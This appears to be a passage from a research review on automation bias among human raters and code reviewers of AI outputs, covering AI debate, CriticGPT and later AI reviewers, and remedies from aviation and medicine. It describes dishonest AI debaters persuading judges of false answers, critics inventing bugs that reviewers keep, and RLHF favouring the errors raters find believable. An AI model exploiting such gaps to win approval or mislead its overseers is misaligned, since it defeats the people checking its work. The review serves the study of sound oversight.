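In 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters could fix that, although the dishonest side would improve too. The judges also overlooked a clear argument in 38% of these debates. In a third, they stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the argument that had just swayed them. Requiring one more round would be a simple remedy.

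True arguments may not be much more persuasive than false ones to a judge who doesn't know the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested conversations in which a model argued for one answer. True and false answers were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their initial view. False answers were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The difference in persuasiveness between true and false answers was also smaller when models did the persuading than when people did.

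These were one-sided conversations, and an opponent might have exposed the false arguments. But the judge would also have to assess the opponent's reply. If both sides sound equally plausible and the judge can't check either, the debate may end in a stalemate. A stalemate is better than confidently accepting a wrong answer, provided the judge can say "I don't know".

In these experiments, one of the two debated answers was also always right. When raters compare two chatbot answers, both may be wrong, and a debate between them could leave the judge more confident in whichever one wins. A developer could instead have one debater argue that an answer is correct and the other that it contains an error. The second debater would then have to find the error, which is harder than defending an answer already supplied.

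## Code reviewers given AI-written critiques

A critic is a model that looks for mistakes in an answer instead of arguing for a rival one. Its criticisms could stop raters from approving errors they would otherwise miss. But a rater who believes a false criticism rejects good work, which is also a commission error.

OpenAI researchers tested AI-written critiques on summaries before they tried them on code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. People found it 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

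The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid whether the people listing them had the model's help (71%) or not (73%). But people with help listed more criticisms, so by these figures the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39.

### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, which they called CriticGPT, to criticise computer programs. They used RLHF, but with an extra step at the start:

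1. Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered program.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on those ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score highly.

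The contractors knew where the bug was, so they couldn't easily be misled by a critique that sounded authoritative but missed it. Raters in ordinary RLHF often don't know where the errors are, which makes them easier to mislead.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT also reviewed programs themselves. They had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

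CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors did. The paper gives the exact shares only in charts. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. McAleese and colleagues think unaided contractors did badly mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the programming libraries and some bugs were hard to spot.

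CriticGPT had trained on inserted bugs, so testing it on them may overstate its performance. The researchers therefore also used programs with natural bugs, though these favoured human reviewers because an earlier human rater had already found each one. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural ones.

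### More bugs found, more bugs invented

The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance between the two would produce the best ratings for training.

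Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started with its critique already filled in, as in pre-annotation, and could keep, delete, edit or add comments. They mostly kept or deleted comments. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The model alone did not match this combination at any setting of λ.

### Did reviewers believe the invented bugs?

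Contractors reviewing code with CriticGPT probably believed some of the problems it invented. The critiques they wrote with it contained more invented or trivial problems than those they wrote alone, so they left in some that they should have deleted. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing an invented problem, but it doesn't give a rate.

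Every program in the main experiments had known bugs, so those experiments couldn't measure how often reviewers rejected correct programs.

In another test in the paper, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time.

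McAleese and colleagues present this as evidence that CriticGPT found hundreds of missed errors. It probably did find many, but these answers had no gold labels, so some of the 24% could be good answers that contractors rejected because of a false criticism. The contractors clearly weren't deferring to every criticism, since they didn't report such a serious problem in the other 76% of cases.

In one experiment that did have gold labels, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests, and they couldn't run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The critic may have missed the bugs, since the researchers had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but used only one critique of each. True criticisms may also have helped contractors about as often as false ones misled them.

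### Reviewers look where the AI looked

A critique can also lead a reviewer to neglect the code it doesn't mention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted problems, from logic bugs to misleading documentation. For some programs, they started with a ChatGPT review that they could edit.

The reviewers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised. Independent developers later rated these as less severe, on average, than the planted problems or the extra ones people found unaided. But keeping a minor complaint isn't necessarily an error, and the study didn't measure how many of the complaints were false.

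Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both with and without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's reviews already included 42% of the problems on average, so developers who kept those and found half of the rest would have reached about 71%. Instead, the developers mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had picked out and found few other planted problems. The 71% figure is probably too high a standard, because the problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people. Still, the developers' misses resemble the mammogram readers' omission errors on unmarked cancers.

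The reviews saved no time either, even in a third condition where the supposed AI review listed every planted problem. Developers still had to check each comment against the code.

### AI reviewers in 2026

CriticGPT saw a short program and could neither run it nor open related files. Newer AI reviewers can do both, and they find many more of the bugs that matter in real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes that had each introduced a known bug into a public software project. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people found the rest later. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code.

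Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people had caught plus 64.2% of the half they had missed. But no person saw the AI's comments. The figure assumes that people would search as carefully with an AI review as they had without one, and Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that they wouldn't. Claude Opus 5 also made about six comments per change, and the researchers scored only whether one matched the known bug, so the benchmark has no false alarm rate.

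Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They gave three Claude models 90 AI-written patches (proposed changes to a program) for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

| Model | Effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
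|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

These reviewers missed errors much more often than they invented them. In signal detection terms, Opus at high effort had a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of −0.73, which is a clear lean towards accepting. However, for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong under the stricter tests, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting some of them may have been right. The patches were also unusually hard to judge, much like the programs that passed raters' own tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

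When most of the work an AI reviews is good, many of its objections can still be false alarms. Suppose one patch in six is wrong, roughly the rate that Shen and colleagues give for Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. With Opus's rates at high effort, about 9% of the patches it accepted would be wrong. About a third of the patches it rejected would be correct, and a person who obeyed every rejection would discard them. The one-third estimate is rough because Opus rejected only two correct patches in the experiment.

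### What people do with the comments

These two studies tested AI reviewers without human reviewers. Evidence about how people respond to AI comments comes mainly from companies and public projects, where nobody has established which comments were right.

OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT checks every proposed code change at the company. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examined another company, where developers acted on 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those people suggested.

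These rates measure different things, and none measures accuracy. A programmer who rewrites correct code because of a false alarm counts as a success in the first two. The third, a low adoption rate, shows at least that developers don't accept everything an AI reviewer proposes. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate AI comments, and 46% worried that over-reliance would make reviews shallower.

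Programmers may not always know which review comments to dismiss. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged the assertions poorly and were overconfident. Explanations of the assertions did not help overall.

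### From invented bugs to missed ones

The 2024 finding that a critic can notice bugs that paid reviewers miss still holds, and newer models have strengthened it. The rate of invented bugs is less likely to carry over. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use, and that they deliberately trained its successor to raise fewer false alarms at the cost of missing some bugs. They wanted it to make a comment only when the following is positive:

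value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A critic should be more selective when people are less able to judge its criticisms. Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the programmer can't recognise a false alarm and spends 60 minutes "fixing" correct code, the chance must exceed 54%.

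This choice makes a different form of automation bias more likely. If a reviewer rarely raises false alarms, people have good reason to trust its comments, but they may take a lack of comments as approval. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. They recommend the opposite balance for automatic checks during training, where catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. If developers gave a critic tuned this way to human raters, invented bugs could again become the larger problem.

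The order in which people see the code and the critique may matter too. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, but they didn't test this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

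*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their comments, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes by default, so that reviewers had to click to see them.

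## Which aviation and medical findings carry over to rating model answers

Research in cockpits and clinics has identified several moderators, which are conditions that strengthen or weaken automation bias. If the same conditions affect people who rate model answers, developers could use remedies from that research. Few studies have tested this on raters, so some entries in the third column come from studies of people who used a model to answer questions or check figures.

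| Moderator | Aviation and medicine | Model outputs | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and rare errors | People miss more signals when signals are rare | No test of rare errors | Unknown |
| Early failure of the system | Students who had seen an aid fail accepted fewer wrong diagnoses | Early failures helped only when people learned of them | Yes, with feedback |
| Workload and time pressure | Competing tasks encourage complacency; time pressure has mixed effects | No test on raters; mixed effects on people using AI | Unclear |
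| Expertise | Less experienced doctors are easier to sway | Physicians resisted explanations that misled laypeople; experience made no clear difference in another study | Partly |
| Training and practice | Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors | No controlled test of training; practised raters gained little from an assistant | Unknown |
| Accountability and pay | Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors; assigning accountability had mixed effects | No test of accountability; pay had mixed effects | Unknown for accountability |
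| Attitude to AI | Faith in computers was only weakly related to commission errors | People with favourable attitudes accepted more errors | Same direction, apparently stronger |
| Several people | Two-person crews did no better than one person | Majority votes beat individuals, but by less than independent mistakes would allow | Partly |
| How much the system concludes | Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong diagnoses | Wrong verdicts did more harm than evidence alone | Yes |

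### Rare errors and early failures

People watching for signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) applies this finding to tests on language models. Nobody seems to have varied how often a model errs and measured how many of its errors human raters miss. In the experiments on model answers, typically a fifth to a half of the answers were wrong, but someone rating a strong model's answers to easy questions may see far fewer errors.

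One likely reason for the gap is that studying rare errors takes many ratings. To observe 200 responses to wrong answers, a researcher needs 400 ratings if half the answers are wrong, but 10,000 if 2% are. The experiment would also have to measure sensitivity, the rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a sensible rater approves more readily when errors are rare, even without any loss of attention.

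There is better evidence on early failures. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. For some students the model argued for the right answer to the first four questions, and for others it argued for the wrong one. On the fifth question, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer:

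| Feedback after each question | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Students learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students resisted a model that had failed repeatedly, much as Manzey and colleagues' students did after seeing their aid fail. But feedback also seems to have made a previously perfect model's first mistake more persuasive. Developers who give raters feedback may therefore need to include some of the model's failures.

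The lack of feedback might also explain why early errors made no difference to Beck and colleagues' participants.

### Workload and time pressure

No study seems to have given raters different amounts of time to judge the same model answers. The nearest evidence comes from people solving problems with AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that sometimes suggested a tempting wrong answer. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the others had no time limit.

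When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, 72% followed it with the time limit and 75% without. The limit lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether people worked alone or had a faulty chatbot, so the limit seems to have made the puzzles harder without making people much more likely to defer to the chatbot. In a pooled analysis, though, people under time pressure replaced only 6% of the chatbot's wrong answers with correct ones, about 12 percentage points fewer than usual. The drop in corrections matters less for raters who only have to reject an answer.

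In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 participants use logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. They found more over-reliance under time pressure when recommendations appeared before participants had made their own choice. The recommendations were short and did not come from a language model.

More time doesn't necessarily remove an AI's influence. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people evaluated sources better when they had enough time. But with enough time, people with continuous access to a language model scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without access.

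*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) found that raters took less time to give higher ratings. They had to describe specific problems when they gave a low rating, which would add time, but the pattern also held among the higher ratings, which didn't require this. Hurried raters may miss problems, or good answers may be easier to judge.

### Expertise, training and attitudes

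In the clearest comparison by expertise, physicians resisted convincing wrong explanations that misled laypeople. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no such advantage from expertise among 106 freelancers. Each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, after seeing GPT-4's answer. They knew GPT-4 was right most of the time and had about 20 minutes to research each question.

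Freelancers who reported medical, legal or invented-language experience did not do significantly better. But the analysis related each kind of experience to performance on all 48 questions, so any benefit of medical knowledge that was limited to the surgery questions would hardly have shown up.

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether teaching raters about automation bias makes them approve fewer wrong answers. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, all 192 participants completed a tutorial on questioning a language model, including how to cross-examine it. They then reached 71% accuracy, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's first choice every time. The experiment had no untrained group, so the tutorial may still have helped.

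Attitudes seem to matter more for model outputs than they did in cockpit studies. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. They measured trust after the puzzles, so people may have reported trusting a chatbot because they had just relied on it. Beck and colleagues, who measured attitudes beforehand, found the same pattern.

Expectations may influence ratings directly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied how it presented models to users and concluded that the users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Hiding a model's name, as Arena does, removes one source of expectations.

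### Accountability and pay

Nobody seems to have repeated Mosier and colleagues' accountability experiment with raters of model answers. Researchers have tested the effect of pay more often. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, but the results on early failures suggest that feedback may explain much of the difference.

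Pay helped Recchia and colleagues' freelancers less. In the second of two waves, they could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question, but they still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the mistakes.

### How much the system concludes

The finding that ready-made conclusions do harm has the most direct support in both fields, from the pilots dealing with ice and from the fact-checkers Jain and colleagues studied.

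*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two leading answers. Compared with working unaided, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper calls this asymmetry overreliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because people did no worse than they would have done alone.

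A developer can hide an assistant's verdict from a rater, but can't hide a conclusion that the rater has to judge. The developer could still hide the model's explanation or show the evidence before the conclusion.

### Several raters and a shared mistake

Skitka's two-person crews are a poor guide to panels of raters, who usually judge separately before a developer combines their verdicts. But Skitka also cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups as they did alone, apparently because they tried less hard. Raters who know that others will judge the same answer might also try less hard.

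Even if every rater tries hard, combining their verdicts removes only some kinds of mistake. Suppose three raters judge the same 100 wrong answers, and each approves 20. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them approve a given answer is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A majority vote therefore approves about 10 wrong answers, half as many as one rater.

Now suppose that 15 of the answers repeat a misconception that all the raters hold. Everyone approves those 15, and each rater also approves 5 of the other 85 by accident. Each rater still approves 20, but the majority now approves about 16:

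| Number of raters | Wrong answers approved, independent mistakes | Wrong answers approved, 15 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 25 | Fewer than 1 | 15 |

Requiring all three raters to approve an answer wouldn't catch the mistakes they share, because none of them would object. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore allows for two explanations when judges agree, either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias. Comparing a model with human ratings can't expose shared mistakes either because, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out, a model that repeats people's errors will agree with them.

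The same limit applies to numerical scores. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for the expected squared error of an average of k raters:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here the bias is how far the raters' scores are off on average, V is the variance of their individual errors around that average, and γ is the correlation between those errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. If raters score an answer half a point too high on average, with V = 1 and γ = 0.2, the expected squared error is 1.25 for one rater and 0.72 for three, and adding more raters can't bring it below 0.45.

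Raters of model outputs share mistakes, which is probably why majority votes helped less than they could have in Jain and colleagues' study. *ACORN* (2024) varied the number of raters but compared smaller panels with the full panel's majority labels, so it couldn't detect mistakes that most of the full panel shared.

Seeing the same AI answer may make raters' mistakes more alike. In Recchia and colleagues' study, freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Ten others who worked without AI averaged 73%, but their scores varied three times as much, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to estimate the spread well, but scores would cluster as they did among people who saw GPT-4's answers if most of them accepted the same ones.

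Having raters who know different things helps more than having more raters. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a small pretest in which a programmer and two psychologists looked for planted errors in a software specification. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer flagged a security flaw, so a majority vote would have missed it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the same principle to medicine, where a language model is useful as a second reader only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the doctor.

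### How rating differs from flying

Pilots could check the aid against reliable instruments, but a rater often has only the answer and a slow search through sources that may be wrong, irrelevant or hard to understand. Telling raters to check more may therefore help them less than it would help pilots. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers had 20 minutes to research each question. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right.

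In some rating work, as in a cockpit, people can check the output against other evidence. The emissions figures came with a table to check them against, and a programmer can run a program. But the programmer still has to think of a test that would expose the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence.

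The two jobs also differ because pilots use an automated aid to judge something else, such as the state of an engine, while raters judge the automated output itself. Researchers therefore can't remove the output to see how a rater would have done without it. They can ask the rater to answer the question alone, but that measures a different skill. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that language-model outputs can be partly correct or subjective, whereas the simulated cockpit aids gave instructions that were clearly right or wrong.

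Finally, cockpit aids were not trained on pilots' approval, but RLHF trains models on raters' approval and can therefore favour the mistakes that raters find most believable. Suppose raters approve 30 of a model's 100 wrong answers. If training doubles the ratio of approved to rejected kinds of wrong answer, from 30:70 to 60:70, raters will approve 46% of wrong answers without becoming any less careful. The evidence that ordinary RLHF does this is mixed, but raters' error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

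### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

Because of these differences, critics have reason to object to the name "automation bias". It suggests that people accept an answer because a machine produced it, but they may accept it because the argument is good, because it fits what they already believe, or because they have nothing to check it against.

Some evidence supports the objection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some students saw only a message stating which answer was correct according to the "LLM Assistant". Of these, 17% switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the model. The conversation evidently had a much larger effect than the label. In another experiment, students followed a language model more often than a human adviser (83% compared with 65%), but the model's arguments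 may simply have been better.

Researchers have proposed other names, but each has problems. For example, Recchia and colleagues call their result confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. But the result may not show bias. Participants' existing belief that GPT-4 was probably right was true, and a fair-minded person who found support for part of a wrong answer might also have become more confident in it.

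Shaw and Nave prefer the term "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they counted every wrong chatbot answer that people followed as surrender, without measuring how carefully people had thought. The chatbot's mistakes were the intuitive wrong answers that people are prone to give to the study's puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of the people counted as surrendering would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

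"Overreliance" is broader. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* uses the term for relying on AI without adequate verification, which could include accepting a correct answer. Other researchers use it only when people do worse with AI than without it, so readers have to check which meaning applies in a given paper.

The case for keeping the term "automation bias" is that its usual definitions describe what people do without specifying a cause. Kahn and colleagues define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which covers a rater who approves an answer instead of checking it. The original research didn't isolate the machine's influence either. Skitka concluded that the bias was unique to automated settings after comparing students who had an automated aid with students who had none, but a fallible human adviser might have misled them just as often.

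When a rater judges a single answer without an assistant, "over-acceptance" is a safer term than "automation bias" because it doesn't imply a cause. To test how much attributing an answer to an AI matters, researchers could show raters identical answers, randomly attributed to a person or an AI. If raters accepted more errors under the AI label, hiding the label would help. If they accepted the same number, developers would do better to find raters who can recognise the mistakes.
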